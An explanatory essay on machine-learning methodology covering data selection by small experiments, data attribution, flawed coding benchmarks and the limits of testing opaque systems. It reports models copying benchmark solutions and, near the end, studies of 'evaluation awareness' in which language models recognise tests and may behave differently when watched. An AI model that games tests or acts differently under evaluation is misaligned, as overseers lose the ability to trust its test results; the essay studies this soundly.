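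A developer who only wants to compare two architectures may not need to forecast abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. The developer can choose whichever design reaches a given loss with less computation. This works only while the data stays the same, because a lower loss on different data may just mean that the text is easier to predict, as with the Wikipedia example earlier.

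### How a team selects data

Suppose a team starts with an archive of web pages, including a recipe for lentil soup. Software first extracts the recipe's text from the surrounding menus and advertisements. Simple rules then discard pages that look like rubbish, such as those that are very short or repeat the same line. The recipe passes. Next, the team looks for duplicates and finds that 40 other sites have copied the recipe with small changes. Whether it removes them depends on how similar two pages have to be to count as duplicates.

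A small learned system then scores the quality of each page. If the team has trained it to recognise educational text, the recipe may score 2 out of 5, so the team keeps it with a cut-off of 2 but not with a cut-off of 3. The team mixes the remaining pages with other sources, such as computer code and scientific papers, in chosen proportions. It trains a small model on each version of the dataset, compares the models' benchmark scores, and trains the large model on the version that produced the best results.

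Every step requires a choice, and the options multiply. Three sets of rules, three ways to remove duplicates, four cut-offs and ten mixtures make 360 possible datasets. The quality score is perhaps the clearest example of judgement, because someone must choose the pages used to train the system to recognise good text. Choosing the benchmarks also takes judgement, since a team that tests only school subjects will probably find that textbooks are excellent data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that neither theory nor intuition offers much guidance on these choices, so developers have to train models to compare the options.

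Two public datasets of 2024, FineWeb and DataComp-LM, are well-known products of this work. FineWeb has a version limited to educational pages, and other teams have reused the system that scores them. The DataComp-LM team compared ways of removing duplicates, cleaning text and scoring quality, relying heavily on small models of a single size. But Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *DataDecide* (2025) that the team did not train its largest model on several competing datasets. The team showed that its method could produce a good dataset, but not whether a dataset that did worse in the small trials would have done best with the largest model.

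### How often the small winner wins

Magnusson and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether small experiments can guide data selection. They made 25 datasets, including versions of FineWeb and DataComp-LM with different filters and mixtures. On each, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts per size. This produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 GPU hours. They trained models of the largest size on every dataset, including those that had done poorly at smaller sizes.

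They then checked, for each of the 300 pairs of the 25 datasets, whether the dataset that did better in a small model also did better in the largest, based on the average score across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models were also trained on proportionally more text, so each of these small runs needed only about 2% of the computation of a run with the largest model.

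The team also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to models of several sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None led to better decisions than a single-size comparison that used the same amount of computation. This is surprising, because a scaling law can in principle predict when a dataset that does worse in small models will do better in large ones, which a single-size comparison must miss. Errors in fitting probably cancelled out this advantage.

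Small models predicted the best dataset much better on some benchmarks than on others. Tiny models were enough for some science questions, but results on a set of yes-or-no questions were hardly predictable until the models reached full size. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved so few problems that their scores were almost useless. When the team instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, it picked the right dataset about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

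An accuracy of 80% could be very good or rather poor, because the measure counts a mistake between two nearly equal datasets the same as choosing one that is much worse. Scores at the largest size could vary by about two percentage points between repeats, so losing a fraction of a point matters little. However, the largest model here had a billion parameters, only about seven times as many as the small ones. Kimi K2 has a trillion, and nobody has published a comparable test near that size.

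### When the settings decide the winner

The 25 datasets shared a recipe for setting hyperparameters at each size. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing a recipe can make the wrong dataset look best, because a development team would tune the hyperparameters for whichever dataset it finally used. In one experiment, they compared the DataComp-LM data with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

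They explain this with a calculation for a single training step. The step changes the loss on test text by approximately

−η × g + ½ × η² × h

where η is the learning rate, g measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that the test text requires, and h measures how much curvature spoils the step. Suppose dataset 1 has g = 1 and h = 8, and dataset 2 has g = 0.9 and h = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.0096 and dataset 2 by 0.0088. At 0.1, dataset 1 lowers it by 0.06 and dataset 2 by 0.07, so the order has reversed.

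With a very low learning rate, the second term almost disappears. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing datasets at rates far too low for ordinary training. They ranked 23 datasets with a model of 125 million parameters, then with a model of a billion parameters tuned separately for each dataset. When they trained the small model at a common learning rate of 0.0003, the two rankings differed greatly. At 0.00001, the correlation between them was above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. They also proved that the method preserves the order in very wide networks with random inner functions, the kind Rahimi and Recht studied.

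Here theory made a small experiment more trustworthy, but the proof does not cover real language models, so the trials remain the main evidence. At a very low learning rate, a dataset does well if it resembles the test text, so however many trials the team runs, it still has to decide what text a good model should be able to predict.

### Mixing sources

Proportions are harder to choose by trial because so many mixtures are possible. With 17 sources and shares set in steps of 10%, there are about 5.3 million. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), the developers of a method called RegMix trained 512 models of only a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 sources. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's result from the proportions, then tested its predictions on models with up to a billion parameters. The paper points out that statisticians have long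 had methods for experiments in which the ingredients must add up to 100%, and that these methods can help researchers decide which mixtures to try.

DoReMi, another method, adjusts the proportions of training data while a small model trains, then uses the resulting proportions to train the large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes such uses of small models as approximations that give up some performance to save money.

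The approximation seems to get worse for difficult skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that researchers have validated automated methods like RegMix only on simple general abilities, and that very small models tend to give inaccurate predictions when a team also wants good mathematics and programming. If a model cannot yet do arithmetic, experiments on it are little help in finding which textbooks would teach it algebra. Many developers therefore experiment with mid-sized models, which are more accurate but too expensive for many research institutes.

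### Tracing outputs to training examples

All these trials compare whole datasets. Researchers would learn more if they could tell which examples caused a model to do something, because they might then predict the effect of adding similar ones. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two models, but nobody can do this for each of billions of examples.

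An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It combines the slope of the loss for the training example, the slope for the output and the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters would have moved. The curvature is difficult to calculate because a full table of it has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers therefore approximate it or avoid calculating it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a system that looks up the training passages most similar to an output. Its developers say that the lookup does not show what caused the output.

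Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a model's output and look for the training examples that influenced it. They adjust the model to make that output more likely, and separately less likely, and pick out the examples whose losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the general problem open.

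It is uncertain how far to trust any of these estimates. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a controlled test of whether influence functions find training examples with the property researchers are looking for. The examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property, and the results varied with the kind of behaviour, the model size and the approximation. Interventions provide better evidence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes experiments that trace a mechanism inside a model to particular training data, then change the data to see whether the mechanism still forms in the same way.

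*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution methods should be judged by whether they improve decisions about training data. It also warns that the examples with the most influence so far may not be the best ones to show the model next, because a model that has already learned a fact from a thousand pages gains little from another. The paper argues that attribution is distinctive because, unlike a comparison of benchmark scores, it can explain why some data helped.

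### Whether the field lacks a theory of data

The evidence somewhat supports the claim that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Small experiments are a decent guide to large-scale results when researchers change the model and keep the data fixed, but *Small-Scale Experiments* says that they have limited power to predict those results when the data changes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists basic open questions about data, such as why some mixtures work better than others and how much removing duplicates should help.

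But a theory of data alone would probably not be enough. In Wang's experiment, the better of two datasets changed with the learning rate, so a theorist could not have identified it from the text alone. The value of a dataset also depends on what people want the model to do. A collection of legal documents may be excellent for a model that drafts contracts and nearly useless for one that writes programs. The formula that Cagnetta and colleagues derived has a similar limit, because it can predict how quickly the loss falls but not whether the model learns anything people need. Developers lack a theory that connects the text, the training method and the tasks. Such a theory would be closer to what Simon and colleagues mean when they ask for both kinds of theory.

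Such a theory may also be less urgent than it sounds. If a 2% trial picks the right dataset four times in five, and most of its mistakes are between datasets that are almost equally good, a theory would have to be very accurate to be worth using. It would matter much more if small trials fail for difficult skills or at very large sizes, and there is some evidence that they fail for difficult skills.

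Researchers could test whether small experiments can stand in for theory by extending DataDecide. They would prepare new datasets that differ in difficult material such as mathematics and code. One team would rank the datasets from measurements of the text, the training settings and the intended tasks, without training any models on them. A second team would rank them using small trials on the same computing budget. Both would publish their rankings before a third team trained a large model on each dataset and measured how far each team's first choice fell short of the best. At ten billion parameters, each of these runs would need about 100 times as much computation as the largest in DataDecide, so probably only a few companies could afford the test. If the small trials' first choice performed almost as well as the best, developers could go on selecting data without a theory. If it performed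 much worse and the first team's choice did not, developers would have good reason to use theory in their most expensive decisions.

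## Whether experiment without theory produces understanding

If small trials keep picking the right dataset, a developer can keep building better models without learning why one dataset beat another. People who object to this may mean that nobody knows why a method works, such as why networks train faster with the Adam update rule, or how a trained model gets from an input to an output, such as how a medical model arrives at a diagnosis. These complaints need separate answers, because researchers could explain exactly why Adam trains networks quickly and still not know how a network trained with it recognises a tumour.

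### Guesses and hidden tuning

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that researchers often present guesses about why a method works as established explanations. One of their examples is batch normalization, whose inventors credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift" but never said how to measure the shift. A later paper nevertheless called it well known that this shift makes deep networks hard to train.

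Lipton and Steinhardt do not object to guessing. The inventors of dropout, which switches off random units during training, compared it at length to sexual reproduction, but they did so in a section headed "Motivation", where readers would not mistake the comparison for a finding. Mathematics can also disguise a guess. When Lipton was a student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to be impressed even by equations they can hardly follow. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise some of their own papers.

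Researchers also credit improvements to the wrong cause. They often change several things at once, report a better score and emphasise the most original change. Melis and others retested a series of new network designs for language, each of which had seemed to improve on the last. The LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, beat them all when it was carefully tuned, so the published gains had come from better hyperparameters.

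An ablation can reveal this kind of mistake, but Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. It can show that a component matters without showing why. Researchers can also learn a lot without proposing a new method. For instance, some who examined a reading comprehension test found that a model could answer many of the test's questions from a single sentence.

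### The best of 20 useless variants

An apparent improvement can be due entirely to luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variants of a model, and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look about 1.87 × 0.3 = 0.56 points better than average.

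| Useless variants tried | Average lead of the best one, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

A reader who hears only about the winner may be convinced that it is better, because a single useless variant would do this well only about 3% of the time. If the team trains the winner again from new random starts and tests it on new examples, its expected lead falls to zero, whereas a real improvement would still be expected to lead.

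Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most experiments in machine learning are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for patterns and promising ideas, while confirmatory research tests a definite claim with a design fixed in advance. Trying 20 variants is good exploration, but a team should not report the best variant's score as a test of that variant.

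Repeating the run removes luck but not bias, because people who invent a method usually choose the datasets and know their own method better than its rivals. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting how long patients survive, in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the measure of performance and how the researchers combined the results. They also cite a review that found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, in predicting clinical outcomes. They picked these cases because the original claims had failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, which they say nobody knows.

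They want more replications and more "neutral" comparisons, in which people who know all the methods about equally well test existing ones on datasets chosen beforehand. They also warn against treating significance tests as a cure. These tests assume a random sample from some population, and it is unclear what population a handful of benchmark datasets represents.

### Retesting the optimizers

The speed-up measured for an optimizer can depend heavily on the details of the comparison. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) retested 11 optimizers against AdamW, a common version of Adam, with all of them tuned equally. One was SOAP, which, like Muon, treats the weights between two layers as a table. Its inventors had claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, but the retest found 1.2 to 1.3 times for models with 300 million and 520 million parameters.

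Published figures for Muon varied more. The original experiment gave a speed-up of 1.3 times, Moonshot AI later reported 2 times, and another team found only 1.1 to 1.2 times. Wen and colleagues point out that in one comparison the learning rate had not fallen to its final value, which may have favoured Muon. The gains are probably real, but developers who relied on the highest figure would have greatly overestimated them.

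The size of a speed-up also depends on whether it is measured in passes through the data or in running time. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after 1,024 passes. But each pass took 1.45 times as long with Muon, so AdamW could have made about 1,485 passes in the same time. The advantage was considerably smaller when measured by running time.

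None of these retests explains when Muon will help. In *Beyond Adam* (2026), researchers trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. Muon beat AdamW on a solid called CDP but did consistently worse on liquid water. The two cases also used different network architectures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the material or the network made the difference. The researchers recommend SOAP as a default and leave Muon's poor result on water unexplained.

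### Two coding benchmarks

Retests are of little use if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the existing code, and must produce a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws.

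The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details a correct fix did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the official fixes would probably score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already near that limit.

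OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, evidently because those problems were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month improvement. A rise in the score was therefore no longer good evidence of better programming, though this does not prove that memorisation caused the improvement, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

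OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks among 731, and human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had separately judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

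If 30% of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587, so at least 75 of those must have been broken. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could account for some of these, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

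In these audits, engineers found the faults by reading the problems and running the tests, without needing a theory of learning. Experimenters can therefore correct their own mistakes. But the first audit came about 18 months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, and developers had used the scores to judge progress in the meantime.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions or by its use

Better benchmarks would show more reliably which methods work, but not why. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, thinks the field is divided between people who pursue benchmark scores and people who prove theorems about idealised networks. He proposes that researchers start with an idea about how a system works, derive a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right (a "signature"), and design an experiment to look for it.

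One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two examples. A blend of 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The idea is that training on blends makes the network behave more simply between its training examples. If so, its score for "dog" should rise in a nearly straight line as the cat photograph gradually turns into the dog photograph. Researchers can check this directly, as well as whether the network memorises fewer wrong labels. A higher benchmark score would not distinguish this explanation from others.

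Diaz-Rodriguez also wants experimenters to say where the pattern should disappear and to include changes that should have no effect. Such experiments can be small, which would help researchers who cannot afford large models. The experiment that added noise to batch normalization was of this type and needed no general theory.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that an explanation is valuable if people can use it elsewhere. They discuss puzzling effects that attract a lot of research but rarely appear in practical systems. One is "grokking", in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples until much later in training, when it suddenly starts doing well. This happens mostly with small, artificial datasets. Jeffares and van der Schaar think explaining such an effect in isolation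 may be worth no more than solving a puzzle.

Researchers counted the prime numbers among networks' rounded parameters to illustrate a useless explanation. The count closely followed the networks' performance on new examples, both in grokking and in another well-known puzzle. The researchers could have invented a story about hidden arithmetic to explain this, but nobody would build a better network by changing the number of primes. They also note that one can always explain a network's output by listing every calculation inside it. Such an explanation is complete and correct, but it teaches no general principle.

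The prime-number story would fail both standards, because it predicts nothing reliable about other networks. If an idea makes correct predictions but has no known use, Diaz-Rodriguez would count it as progress, whereas Jeffares and van der Schaar would give it low priority. One objection to their view is that nobody can foresee which ideas will be useful. They answer that a rough estimate is still better than a random guess.

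Judging research by its usefulness is fair when people are deciding what to fund, but predictions are a better test of understanding. Researchers can check a prediction within weeks, while a use may take years to appear. For example, the mathematics of infinitely wide networks eventually led to the rule for transferring learning rates, but someone who judged it only by its early uses might have abandoned it. Usefulness is also weak evidence of understanding, since batch normalization was extremely useful even though its accepted explanation was probably wrong.

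### Learning from a model that nobody can read

Knowing why a training method works would not explain what a particular trained model has learned. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) thinks scientists can still learn much about the world from such an opaque model, contrary to a common assumption. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

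In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling built a very simple model of segregation. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races, and moved a coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, so mild preferences could in principle segregate a city. The model was easy to understand, but it was not evidence that preferences had segregated any real city. Researchers found limited evidence for that only about 20 years later, in studies of where people wanted to live.

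Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence connecting it to the real cause |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| 78 diseases, from medical records | Partial, because some patterns may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
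| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Weak, because grooming and the way people pose may explain the result |

Given five photographs of each man in a pair, the last network picked out the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers thought the result supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network could have reached the same accuracy by using hairstyles and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the differences in what people can learn from them must come from the evidence.

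Sullivan argues convincingly that much of the evidence has to come from outside the network, since even complete knowledge of its calculations would not show what causes sexual orientation. But opacity can make it harder to establish the link between a network and the phenomenon it is used to study. Sullivan mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers discovered this mistake using methods that show which parts of a picture influence the answer, so they had to learn something about how the network worked.

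The skin cancer network is also less reliable than it appears from the table. Its developers trained it mostly on images of white skin, and Sullivan accepts that it is unreliable on other skin. Lipton and Steinhardt objected to calling it "dermatologist-level", because dermatologists deal with a wide variety of circumstances, while the network had shown a low error rate only on examples like those in its training data.

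Sullivan is also asking what people can learn about the world, which is different from asking why a model gave a particular answer. She agrees that opacity can prevent people from understanding the model itself. A patient who wants to know why a network classified one mole as cancerous needs to understand the model, and interpretability experiments such as those on rhyme are a more direct way to do that.

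### The ideal of learning without theory

Andrews criticises the hope that learned systems will find the truth in raw data without help from theory, which goes further than using an opaque model. A report by two British scientific institutions described the standard use of machine learning in science as a search for patterns that ignores where the data came from and what people already know. Andrews argues that nobody can work this way, because people have to decide what to measure, what to leave out and what the numbers represent.

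Andrews gives AlphaFold as an example of success. Its developers chose data that reflected knowledge of evolution and built the architecture specifically for predicting protein structure. They also designed a loss that penalised impossible chemical bonds and gave extra weight to the orientation of a protein's parts.

The example of failure comes from research that measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Scientists often use software to reduce these measurements to a two-dimensional picture, then interpret groups of dots as types of cell. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested this practice by forcing the data into arbitrary shapes, including an elephant. The elephant preserved the important relationships between cells at least as well as the standard pictures did. Andrews calls the practice "intuition laundering" because scientists can see whatever they expect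 in the picture and then cite it as evidence.

Andrews chose both cases, so they cannot show how often a lack of theory causes bad science. The elephant is still strong evidence against this way of making pictures, and Chari and Pachter found that methods designed to look for particular features revealed much more. But Andrews uses "theory" to mean any prior knowledge of the subject, such as the chemistry of proteins, so one can accept the whole argument and still doubt that there will ever be a general theory of learning.

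### When prediction is enough

Engineers can reply that they need predictions, not understanding. A post office that uses a network to read handwritten postcodes needs to know how often the network makes mistakes, and the post office can find out by checking a sample of letters. Sullivan concedes that in such a case there may be nothing to explain and the network may be just a tool for prediction.

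The reply is sound for the post office because it can measure the result it wants, and next month's letters will be much like this month's. It is weaker for a developer who wants to use Muon on a new material. Past results are mixed, and without knowing what caused the difference, the developer has to run another trial, which is acceptable if the trial is cheap. The coding benchmarks had a different problem, because their scores partly measured what models remembered and which function names they happened to choose.

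Someone who wants to change an outcome also has to know what causes it, and a model can predict the outcome without identifying the cause. A model might predict a disease accurately from whether a doctor ordered a particular test, because doctors order that test for patients they are already worried about. A hospital could use the model to decide whom to examine first. But if the hospital stopped ordering the test, it would not prevent any cases, and the model's predictions would probably get worse.

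### Comparing forecasts

A forecasting contest could show whether experiments alone produce understanding of a method. One group would receive the method's scores on many benchmarks. The other would receive the results of controlled experiments that tested competing explanations and used as much computation as the benchmarks. Neither group would have a general theory. Both would predict how well the method would work on new datasets and architectures, and people with no stake in the method would then test it. If the second group's forecasts were clearly better, the controlled experiments would have given that group understanding that scores do not provide.

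Medical researchers could test Sullivan's claim about opacity in a similar way. They would use an opaque network and a simple, easily understood statistical model to identify possible causes of disease, then test both sets in clinical trials. If about the same share of each set turned out to be real causes, the results would support Sullivan's view. If the network's share were much smaller, scientists would have good reason to examine how a network works before paying for trials based on its output.

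## Whether a system nobody understands can be relied on

The post office described earlier can rely on a network nobody can explain because it can count the network's mistakes. Whether such a count is enough for a hospital depends on how rare errors must be and how closely the test cases resemble those the network will handle in use.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and a team tests it on n independent ones. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

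(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e to the power −np, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the team cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
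| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a team that sees one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to support a claim that the rate is no more than one in a million.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes far more trials than ruling out common ones. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day and failed once in a million would still fail a thousand times a day, which may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for fatal medical advice. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to fly 1,000 aircraft continuously for about 340 years.

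The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real use, and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A team can easily lose independence. For example, it might write 3,000 questions and produce 1,000 rewordings of each, making three million trials. If the system handles every rewording of a question alike, the team has effectively run only 3,000 trials and can rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

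### Cases that the tests did not include

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases people use to train or test a system and those it handles in use. Suppose that a system fails on 1% of questions of one unusual kind and on no others. If such questions make up one in 100,000 of those in the test, there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures in three million trials. If they make up one in 100 of the questions in use, the system fails about once in 10,000 questions, which is 100 times the upper limit that the rule of three gives after three million trials without a failure.

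*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that relied heavily on ink marks to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The marks improved the network's score on test images from the same source, but they would be missing from a photograph taken before a doctor had looked at the lesion.

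In that case the mistake came from the data, and any network trained on the same data would probably make it too. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in a different problem, which they call underspecification: a training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of them more or less by chance.

To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, all starting from the same pre-trained version. They tested both groups on damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

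| Test images | Standard network: average accuracy | Spread | Larger network: average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the spread in scores between copies of the standard network was more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones, so a developer who chose the copy with the best standard score would have gained almost nothing there. The larger network did much better on damaged images, but its copies still varied more on most of them than on ordinary photographs.

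The researchers found the same pattern in a network designed for real clinics, which detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed alike on the four types of camera used in training but differed more on a fifth, new type. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more in small samples. The researchers checked for this and found that chance alone was unlikely to explain the larger differences.

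"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" recommends "stress tests", which check directly for each property people need, such as equal accuracy on all cameras. These tests would have caught the retina network's problem with a new camera, but only if someone had thought to test one. Processor designers had the same difficulty with Spectre and Meltdown, because nobody had written a requirement about what could remain in the cache.

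### Models that can tell a test from real use

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, unlike a drug, which has the same chemical effects in a trial as it does when prescribed. This is because the model's output depends on the text it receives, and tests are often recognizable as tests. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply that the model is conscious.

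In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. They report each model's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always ranks the test record higher scores 1.

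The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. An earlier study, by Needham and others in 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 but used a different collection of records, so comparing the two studies' scores does not give an exact measure of how much models improved.

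Some of the measured ability depends on style. Every model used as a judge, whoever developed it, rated sessions produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. Which model produced a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this, but the records came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

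Some evidence suggests that models could behave differently in tests, though an ability to recognise tests when asked is not itself evidence of this. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal patterns connected with recognising tests. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

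Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, and gives the same warning. A more direct method is to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

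Suppose that a model always behaves well when its input looks like a test, and that this is true of a share r of the trials. Only the remaining trials reveal how it behaves in use, so the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If r is 99%, three million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the team can rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000. If r is 100%, the trials provide no evidence about how the model behaves in use. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, and nobody has shown that any current model does this. Still, making the tests look more like real use would help much more than running more tests of the same kind.

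### The case for relying on tests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors routinely, and rightly, rely on treatments whose workings nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London concludes that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable medical AI system to a more accurate one. He thinks regulators should instead insist on good evidence of accuracy for a clearly defined use.

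He also warns that explanations in medicine are often wrong. In one well-known case, many doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who have them are more likely to die. The reasoning was plausible and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so doctors had reason to keep prescribing them until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

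London's argument is convincing as a defence of clinical trials, but most evaluations of learned systems are much weaker than trials. In a trial, doctors randomly assign patients to a treatment or a placebo and measure the outcome that matters, such as death. A benchmark score is usually a substitute for that outcome, as a regular heartbeat is a substitute for survival. The approved pill also has the same composition as the one tested, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Researchers can run proper trials of learned systems, for example by randomly choosing which doctors use one, and London's argument gives them good reason to.

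Even clinical trials miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it in one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore collect reports after they approve a drug and withdraw the drug if necessary. This works for medicines because a rare side effect usually harms a limited number of people before anyone notices. It may work less well for a widely used model, because every copy has the same flaw and one unusual input can trigger it in many places on the same day.

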